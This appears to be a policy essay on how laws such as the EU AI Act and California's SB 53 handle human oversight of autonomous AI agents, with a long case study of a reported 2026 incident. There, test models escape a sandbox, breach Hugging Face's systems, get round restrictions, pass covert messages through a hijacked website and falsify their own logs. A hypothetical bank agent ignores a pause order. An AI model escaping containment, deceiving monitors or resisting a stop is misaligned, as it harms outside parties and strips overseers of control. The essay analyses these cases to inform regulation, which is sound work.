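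He would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why the task suits an algorithm and why this one is trustworthy. If it relies on human oversight, it would need experiments showing that people can provide that oversight, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed their plans in public and voted.

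The evidence is a good reason not to pass any law that requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. Such a law would produce the constant stream of requests that people stop reading, and a company could cite its human approver even though that person catches only one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic is right about this, even if it has a commercial interest in the matter.

The experiment doesn't show that lawmakers should abandon the duty. It tested people on one dangerous command hidden among many routine ones, which is close to the worst way to use them. In February, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible. A duty to get approval for those alone would mean about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough that people might well read them. Somebody also has to choose the agent's tools, review the cases that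 the software misses and answer to the people the agent harms. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A better response is to keep the duty and add Green's burden of proof to it. The provider of a recruitment agent could run the expensive experiment once, with typical recruiters and sessions of realistic length, and publish how many serious errors the recruiters catch. Each employer could then plant a few errors a week in its own agent's work. The sample need not be huge. If reviewers catch 14 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is very probably between 8% and 22%, which is low enough for a regulator to conclude that the arrangement does not work. Authorities would also avoid much of the cost, because they would inspect results instead of running the experiments themselves.

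The law would still have to define success. Requiring only that the person improve on the software would be too lenient, since the testers in Anthropic's study met that standard by six commands. A fixed catch rate would be clearer, but the right rate for refunds is too low for medical doses. Providers would also be tempted to plant errors that are easy to spot. An authority could reduce that temptation by choosing the errors itself or having an outside evaluator choose them.

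It would also have to decide what happens when no arrangement passes. Green says the agency should then not combine the algorithm with human decisions at all, which for an untrustworthy algorithm in a sensitive decision means going back to people alone. For an agent, the equivalent would be to remove tools or permissions until its overseers can oversee it properly, and to keep it out of the job if they never can. That would amount to a ban on too much autonomy, but the limit would depend on the task and on measured results rather than on whether the agent writes its own code.

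## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: how the rules applied

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which had once called loss of control speculative. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to measure it fully. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, played a smaller part.

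Several of the rules depend on who knew what and when. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage in its own systems, and later resumes the tests |
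| 10–12 July | The models enter Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has also reported to law enforcement, without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

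### Whether it was a loss of control

The EU Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could still shut its models down. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert and later deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI did not report any model resisting.

OpenAI's ability to direct the models was much weaker. It had tried to keep them off the internet and, in many of the tests, to keep them from communicating with each other, but they got round both restrictions. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and the models were back on the internet the day the repairs were finished. The definition joins its three abilities with "or", so losing reliable use of one should be enough to meet it.

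The event looks like a partial and temporary loss of control, and misalignment is among the causes the Code lists. OpenAI could reply that the models were doing what it had asked, since it told them to hack. But one agent, in its written reasoning, described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, so the limits were clear enough for some models to respect them. The damage was probably too small to count as systemic by itself.

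OpenAI does not go that far, calling the event a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. The distinction has little immediate legal effect, because the Code lists loss of control as a risk to assess but sets no deadline for reporting it. It matters more for OpenAI's next risk assessment, in which the company can no longer treat the danger as hypothetical.

Hugging Face also can't easily repeat its 2025 comment that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. But the breach also fits the company's older worry about immature systems, and it didn't involve a model that nobody could switch off.

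### What OpenAI had to tell the EU

The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breach fits the event more easily. OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", so it could hardly argue that the breach was minor. The Code's five-day reporting period starts when a provider learns of its model's involvement, so the report would be due by 25 July. If the damage to OpenAI's research systems also counted as a serious breach, the period might have started with the incident of 5 July, though OpenAI says it did not understand the wider implications at the time.

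Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The public record does not make clear whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

OpenAI's reporting of other incidents has been uneven. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case from the spring in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant website and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers another case, in which a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue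 delay but is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody has released

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty. The test was internal, the affected model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market.

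Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe, so its provider has duties under the Act. Sol's part in the breach was also more than trivial, since OpenAI says that Sol agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

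The argument for a duty to report is therefore fairly strong, but it depends on which models OpenAI happened to test that week. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, the argument would have been much weaker, even though the damage would have been about the same.

The Act might also apply if the breach counts as real-world testing. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption expressly excludes such testing, but that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. One could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once it reaches another company's servers. This reading fits the exemption, which presumably exists because a contained experiment cannot hurt outsiders. But OpenAI never meant to test anything in the real world, and a court might hesitate to treat an accident as real-world testing, which a company has to plan.

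The Code adds to the confusion because its Measure 4.2 also applies while a model is still in development. If Article 2(8) excludes unreleased models from the Act entirely, no legal duty supports that part of the Code. The research model was never intended for release, so a duty that starts on release would never have applied to it.

### Article 14

Article 14 did not apply. Its duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, and an internal hacking test is not one of the high-risk uses it covers. Even without these obstacles, the exemption for testing would probably have covered the research model.

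Article 14 also might not have changed much, because it concerns what people are able to do. OpenAI could already stop its tests and had software that could check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. A duty to assign overseers, like the one Article 26 places on deployers, would have been more relevant, because OpenAI was using its own models and nobody was watching them.

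### California's threshold

In the breach, a model carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is close to the conduct SB 53 was written to address. But the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and the breach was not reportable as a loss of control because nobody was hurt.

The law's remaining provision covers models that deceive their developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that the models may have used deception, but may also have simply used every available means to solve the task. They think the test was arguably not designed to provoke such behaviour, since it measured hacking ability and was not expected to lead to an attack on a real company. They find it hardest to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the harm was limited.

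KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself. KQED also reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

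On 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. But two weeks later, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. On the same day, OpenAI published its description of the event as a warning shot. The falsified logs are much better evidence of deception than anything Arnold and Llerena had in July. It is also awkward for OpenAI to say publicly that its models can now escape human control while maintaining that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased.

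The office kept its position and told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This is true, but few of those incidents involve hundreds of AI agents attacking another company without being instructed to. If the office's reading is right, the deception clause will rarely give California an early warning, which is the clause's only purpose.

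New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would do no better, because they define reportable incidents in the same way. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. The harm was far below the bill's $500 million threshold, so it would not have counted as a critical harm. But the bill required outside audits, and an auditor might have asked why OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on its most dangerous tests. The bill also required an off-switch, which would have added little because OpenAI could already stop the models but didn't know it needed to.

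### The AI Office's powers and staff

On 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and providers can also be fined for supplying incomplete information.

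The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit responsible. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the office had more than 140 staff and that over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Both unit figures are less than half of the 100 staff that the Code's chairs asked for in 2025. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

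On 11 September the Commission's spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, though, the Commission has only requested information. It sent the first requests to several leading developers in August, asking about external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

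An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the investigation as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

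Uuk reports that the Commission sent both companies more questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how each company had since changed its risk assessments and its safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported the same trend, finding that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

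The questions are sensible, but they depend on honest and complete answers, as an open letter to the European Council points out. Pour Demain wrote the letter with The Future Society and CeSIA, two other AI policy organisations, and its supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The three organisations want the AI Office to follow up its requests with every step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, for example about test results and the computing power they use, and to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

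The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows why checking matters. OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily and limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although one of its teams had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. They could therefore describe the models' behaviour but not the company's conduct, which regulators most need to know about.

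### Other pressure on the companies

California's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the hack. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit that asks a court to stop its agents from hacking again, which the company says is without merit. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the suit's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". UK regulators have taken a similar position on companies that deploy agents. This position has one clear advantage over the AI Act and SB 53 here, because responsibility for damage to another company need not depend on whether the model was on the market or how many people it hurt.

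The companies themselves have asked for more rules. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the pace of development needed to slow down, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. These appeals are partly self-interested, because large developers can afford compliance more easily than their smaller competitors. Both companies had also already paused some of their training, so they had good reason to want their rivals held to the same standard.

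### Oversight before release, or better containment?

Supporters of binding oversight say the breach shows that the law applies too late. OpenAI was running a model more capable than any it sold, with fewer safeguards, and the model harmed an outside company before any duty tied to release could apply. Arnold and Llerena expect such incidents to recur, since developers will usually have stronger models internally than the public has. They want the law to focus less on deployment and more on what companies do with models that nobody outside can see. Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

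The details of the case support them. OpenAI already had monitoring software and used it on most of its internal programming agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It could also have monitored the tests without defeating their purpose. A company may have to remove a model's refusals to find out how well it can hack, but it can read the model's reasoning without changing the result much.

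That estimate should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight while it studied the incident. A monitor improved using a known attack will perform better on that attack than on a new one. Küsters also doubts that reading models' reasoning can work as an alarm, because a rare warning sign among millions of test runs is easy to miss among false alarms. He points out that an outage first revealed the problem.

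Others will see the breach as a failure of containment that no duty of human oversight would have prevented. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack. A person spending ten seconds on each would have needed 47 hours without a break to review them, roughly the whole weekend in which the models spread through Hugging Face's systems. An approval trigger would not have helped either, because it depends on software outside the model, and the models had already defeated the software meant to contain them. On this view, OpenAI needed stronger isolation, and a law requiring it to hire people to watch the tests would have made it spend money on the weaker safeguard.

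This is a convincing argument against having people approve each action. It is a weaker argument against oversight in general, because people at OpenAI had two chances to stop the models before the breach. In late May a team saw an agent on the internet that should not have been there, but the people who handled the July outage did not learn why this mattered. They fixed the faults they had found and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. Better isolation might have contained the models in July, and so might a rule that dangerous tests stay off until somebody with authority can explain what went wrong.

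OpenAI has since adopted something similar. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These measures amount to duties of human oversight, and they leave people with a few important decisions instead of thousands of trivial ones. They are company policy for now, so OpenAI can change them. A legislator could copy them into law almost word for word, provided the duty depended on what a model can do and not on whether anyone plans to sell it.

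## How the definitions compare, and why oversight is hard to specify in advance

A rule on autonomous AI has to specify when it applies. Some lawmakers, regulators and researchers have based this on a model's capability, and others on a system's use, the harm it does or the action it takes.

| Text | What brings it into play | Who bears the duty | Human oversight of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Capability of the model | Model provider | Left to the provider |
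| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of the system | System provider and deployer | Required, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Size of the model and developer; for incidents, mostly harm | Model developer | Disclosed |
| White House accord | Action, such as hacking | Six signatories | Left to the companies |
| FSB guidance | Action, such as a large payment | Financial firm | Recommended, at triggers the firm sets |
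| UK regulators' statement | Breach of existing law | Firm that uses or offers the agent | Mostly left to the firm |
| Hugging Face researchers' proposal | Capability to write and run new code | Developer | Replaced by a ban above that level |

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that California and New York base their heaviest duties on the developer's characteristics. Regulators therefore do not have to predict how risky an agent will be in use, but these duties can miss a very capable agent from a small company.

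### A bank's agent under each text

Suppose a European bank uses an agent to pay its business customers' suppliers. A software firm built the agent on a large American developer's model. One night the agent works unattended for eight hours, misreads a file and makes 4,000 transfers of €10,000 each to the wrong accounts, costing the bank €40 million. Near the end of the eight hours, an employee sees a warning and tells the agent to pause, but it carries on.

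Under the EU Code, the agent's failure to pause matters most, and its classification depends on the cause. If the model received the instruction and disregarded it, the bank could not reliably direct the model, which fits the definition of loss of control. But the agent's software may have queued the instruction behind the remaining transfers, so that the model never received it. The fault would then lie in the system, which the Code does not cover. Either way, the Code's duties fall on the model's developer, and a €40 million loss at one bank is probably too small to be systemic. The developer might still have to report the incident if someone tells it about the loss.

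Article 14 fits the failure better because it requires a way to stop a system safely, but it does not apply, since making payments is not a listed high-risk use. If the bank had used the same agent to decide which people get loans, Article 14 would cover it from December 2027.

The payment agent might still come under Article 14 by another route. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission treats a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A firm that marketed a general-purpose office agent without these exclusions could therefore have to meet the duties in Article 14, even if a particular bank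 used the agent only to make payments.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the bank would have to carry out the oversight measures its supplier specified. They read Article 26 as requiring little more than competent staff and passive monitoring. That seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that it is unclear how far that duty extends to complex oversight arrangements.

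SB 53 doesn't cover this case. The agent arguably evaded its user's control by ignoring the pause, and the law lists that kind of conduct, but the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. At €5 million an hour, reaching that threshold would have taken about a week. Nobody was injured, so the developer would not have to report a loss of control either. The amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The White House accord's clause on hacking doesn't apply because the agent had permission to use the payment system.

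The Hugging Face researchers would probably have allowed this agent, since it used a payment tool the developer supplied. If it had written a short program to send the transfers in batches, they would have classed it as fully autonomous, even though the money would have gone to the same wrong accounts.

The approval triggers in the FSB's guidance come closest to addressing the failure, because a limit on the total that the agent could send to unfamiliar accounts would have stopped it early. But the guidance is voluntary, and the bank would have had to think of that limit. Existing law applies whether or not the bank thought of it, but mostly takes effect after the money has gone. UK regulators, for example, would not let the bank blame the agent for customers' losses, and ordinary banking supervision would also apply.

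### The arithmetic of approval

The bank could not realistically have a person approve every transfer. At 30 seconds each, 4,000 reviews take about 33 hours, so five people would have to work through the night. If a trigger selects 80 transfers for review, checking them takes 40 minutes, but nobody checks the transfers below the trigger. In this case, a size limit of €11,000 would have caught nothing.

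Suppose instead that 80 large transfers lost €400,000 each and the other 3,920 lost €8 million in total. A trigger for large transfers would now cover €32 million of the €40 million lost. But reviewers miss errors, and if they refused only 13.6% of these large transfers, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they would save about €4.4 million.

Losses are much smaller if a refusal freezes the agent instead of blocking a single transfer. With a refusal rate of 13.6%, the first refusal comes after about seven requests on average (1 ÷ 0.136). If the 80 requests arrive evenly, one every six minutes, the agent stops after about 45 minutes, when it has lost less than €4 million. This estimate is optimistic, because a reviewer who accepts one wrong transfer will probably accept the next one that looks like it. Still, even a mediocre reviewer can be useful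 if one refusal is enough to stop a repeated error. The freeze has to be enforced from outside the agent, since this agent ignores requests to pause.

### Rules and standards

A bank could calculate all this for itself, but a legislator has to write one text for many banks and many agents. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of how precise laws should be, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or authority decides much of a standard's content afterwards. "No transfer above €100,000 without a second person's approval" is a rule, while Article 14's demand for effective oversight is a standard.

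Rules usually cost more to write. Standards cost more to use, because every bank's lawyers have to predict what "effective" will turn out to mean and a judge then has to decide. People also tend to follow a rule more closely, since they can find out cheaply what it requires. In a simplified form, a rule is worth writing when

n × s > W

where W is the extra cost of writing it, s is the saving each time somebody applies it instead of a standard, and n is the number of times they apply it before it becomes outdated.

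When technology changes rapidly, each rule applies to fewer cases before it becomes outdated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies Kaplow's analysis to technology, argues that the clarity of rules then becomes a liability, because rulemaking is too costly to repeat often. It also argues that laws written for a specific new technology are likely to do harm, not merely repeat prohibitions that general law already contains. The UK regulators' reliance on existing law fits this view.

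The argument is strong against thresholds for what a model can do, since METR raised one of its own within months, but much weaker against triggers based on actions. A payment limit depends mainly on how much the bank can afford to lose, which doesn't change when a developer releases a better model. n can also be large even over a short period, because one agent may reach the same limit thousands of times in a night.

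Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex it is, so a rule can be detailed. A flat limit of €100,000 would delay many harmless payments and let all 4,000 wrong ones through. A more detailed rule could set different limits for familiar and unfamiliar accounts, for single payments and hourly totals, and for day and night. But whoever writes it would need to know more about how agents fail.

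A legislator doesn't have to put all that detail in a statute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses how specific requirements for the most advanced AI should be at each of three levels: legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. For payment agents, a statute could require banks to have approval triggers and show that they work. A financial regulator could then set minimum limits and revise them every year, and each bank could add its own. The FSB has already described the regulator's part of this arrangement, but it has no statutory basis.

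### What nobody knows in advance

Even a detailed rule about single actions can fail, because a sequence of individually harmless steps can cause harm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be routine, but together they may leak customers' data. The same problem can arise between two agents. In a financial firm, an agent on the advisory side might read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, but the exchange may breach the barrier between the two sides.

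Harm can occur even when no secrets are involved. Baum and colleagues imagine an email assistant, the Secretary Agent, that declines meetings for a week and has a good reason each time. Most of those it turns away are students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The head of the research group would have objected to the pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it.

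The knowledge needed to foresee a risk is also split between companies. The developer of the bank's model didn't know that somebody would connect it to a payment network, and the bank may not have known that the model tends to ignore interruptions. A duty on either company alone would require it to foresee something the other is better placed to know. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the work of managing such risks has to continue after release.

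Overseers also have to prepare for behaviour they have never seen. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic kill-switch works only if somebody has specified the event that should trigger it. Testing is less informative than for ordinary software because an agent can take different steps each time it does the same task. A hundred successful nightly runs in a test environment would be encouraging, but the agent could still misread a file on the next run.

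Escalation by the agent, which Safin and Balta recommend for unforeseen cases, would not have protected the bank. An agent that has misread a file may show no sign of uncertainty and so have no reason to escalate.

### Rules over whole sequences of actions

Kaptein and colleagues propose to solve the problem of harmless steps by writing policies about the agent's whole path, meaning everything it has done so far on a task. Before each action, software outside the agent calculates

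π(A, P, s, Σ)

which is a number between 0 and 1. A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is its path so far, s is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a shared record that covers the firm's other agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. The software then lets the action go ahead, pauses the agent (for example, to get human approval) or blocks the action and ends the task.

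Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action, for example to determine whether this agent may make transfers at all. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense, because nothing enforces it.

The bank could write a policy that blocks further transfers once the agent has sent €500,000 to unfamiliar accounts without approval. On the night of the error, the agent would have reached that total after 50 transfers, which took six minutes, although no single transfer was large. The same approach could protect the barrier between advisers and traders, since Σ records which agents have seen which data.

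With several policies, the software combines their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, v is about 0.65, so the software might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts the same danger twice if two policies react to the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues recognize that policies can interact badly and suggest running new ones without enforcement at first to see what they would have blocked.

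A more basic problem is that researchers do not yet have enough records of agents' work, with the real violations marked, to make 0.7 mean a 70% chance of a violation. The paper contains no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company developing the product that the paper uses as an example.

The missing probabilities may matter less to a legislator than they seem to, because Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to be simple conditions that don't need them, such as whether an approval appears in the path. These conditions always produce the same result from the same facts, so an inspector could replay the bank's records and check each decision. A law could require such checks without prescribing a formula.

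Kaptein and colleagues' assumption that agents do not plan around the policies is harder to accept. They call it reasonable for current agents but fragile. Four months later, OpenAI's models repeatedly got round their restrictions and falsified parts of their own logs. An agent that can write code may also bypass the checking software altogether, so Kaptein and colleagues want firms to limit or isolate that ability in high-risk work.

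If the bank rents an agent from a supplier that provides only logs, the checking software can detect a violation but cannot prevent it. If the checking software fails, Kaptein and colleagues want it to block every agent by default. That is the safe choice for most work, but it would stop the bank's payments, so the bank would need a backup.

The proposal also does little to help people foresee which limits they will need. It gives the bank a way to enforce a limit on payments to unfamiliar accounts, but somebody still has to realise that the limit is needed.

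### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues use "anticipatory oversight" to mean setting an agent's terms beforehand and revising them after each inspection, since nobody can specify everything in advance. The terms include limits, conditions for escalation, and broader considerations such as confidentiality or a supervisor's commitment to her students.

They insist that these considerations must not become a closed list of rules, because reasons can outweigh one another in ways that no list captures. Kaptein and colleagues, by contrast, want policies that always return the same answer. The choice between rules and standards therefore also arises inside a single firm. Fixed policies are better for payments, because the bank can count euros and needs consistent decisions. Broader considerations suit a mailbox, where the importance of a meeting depends on who is asking and why.

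The approaches can also work together. Once the head of the research group has discovered through inspection that her agent turns away students, she can add a rule over the sequence of its decisions to catch the pattern next time. The rule could require her approval after the agent has declined three students in a week.

This method works only when people can recover from the mistakes. The research-group head can apologise to her students and offer them new appointments. The bank would make its first revision after losing €40 million. Anticipatory oversight therefore corrects frequent, small errors well but protects poorly against rare, very large ones, unless the firm also limits what the agent can do while people are still learning how it behaves.

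Baum and colleagues require that people be able to express their reasons in a form the agent responds to, check its work against those reasons, and change the reasons quickly. They say a high-risk agent that cannot meet these conditions should not be deployed until it can, and they think the record of current agents suggests that the conditions are not being met.

They also want the person who sets the terms to answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. She would have to explain and justify what she did, but would not necessarily deserve blame. This is useful because she could no longer avoid explaining herself by saying that nobody could have known. The proposal doesn't settle who pays, and it does not yet cover cases where the responsible party is an institution, such as a bank.

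Oversight could become paperwork, with carefully written terms and regular inspections that change nothing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their framework can make such "oversight theatre" identifiable but cannot prevent it. A regulator could start by asking what the last few inspections changed. If they changed nothing in a year of heavy use, they were probably a formality.

### Whether software can be the overseer

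Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. Software is not a natural person, so a provider could not meet this duty with automated monitoring alone, however well it worked. The wording also makes anticipatory oversight difficult, because somebody who sets the terms in January and reads the logs in February has not overseen the agent while it was running. Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14 because escalation can bring a person in during the work. That seems right, as long as the triggers fire and somebody is there to respond.

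But Article 14 allows software to look for anomalies, as long as the person can understand its warnings and stop the system. SB 53 is less clear on this point. A model with an excellent automated monitor and no human supervisor would presumably still have "no meaningful human oversight", although a developer could argue that the people who set up the monitor were overseeing the model through it. This is hardly an issue under the EU Code, since software can provide the monitoring it mentions.

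There is a case for letting software satisfy the duty by itself, because software stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment. A law that required human checks and did not count automated ones would make companies pay for the less effective check.

One experiment is not enough to justify that, however. A monitor may share the agent's blind spots, and an attacker who takes over the monitor can make it approve anything. Kaptein and colleagues treat a check by another AI agent as one more step in the path, so it needs checking too. Software also cannot be held accountable to customers who lost money, or decide on the bank's behalf that a risk is worth taking.

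A better law would require monitoring software that can stop an agent without the agent's cooperation, and evidence of how often that software catches serious errors. It would also require a named person to approve the limits and to decide whether a stopped agent may start again. Article 14 probably permits this arrangement already, but it does not require the monitoring software. At the bank, the software would have cut off the agent's access to the payment network after six minutes and €500,000. The employee would then have had to decide only whether to restart the agent, and she could have taken until morning to do so.
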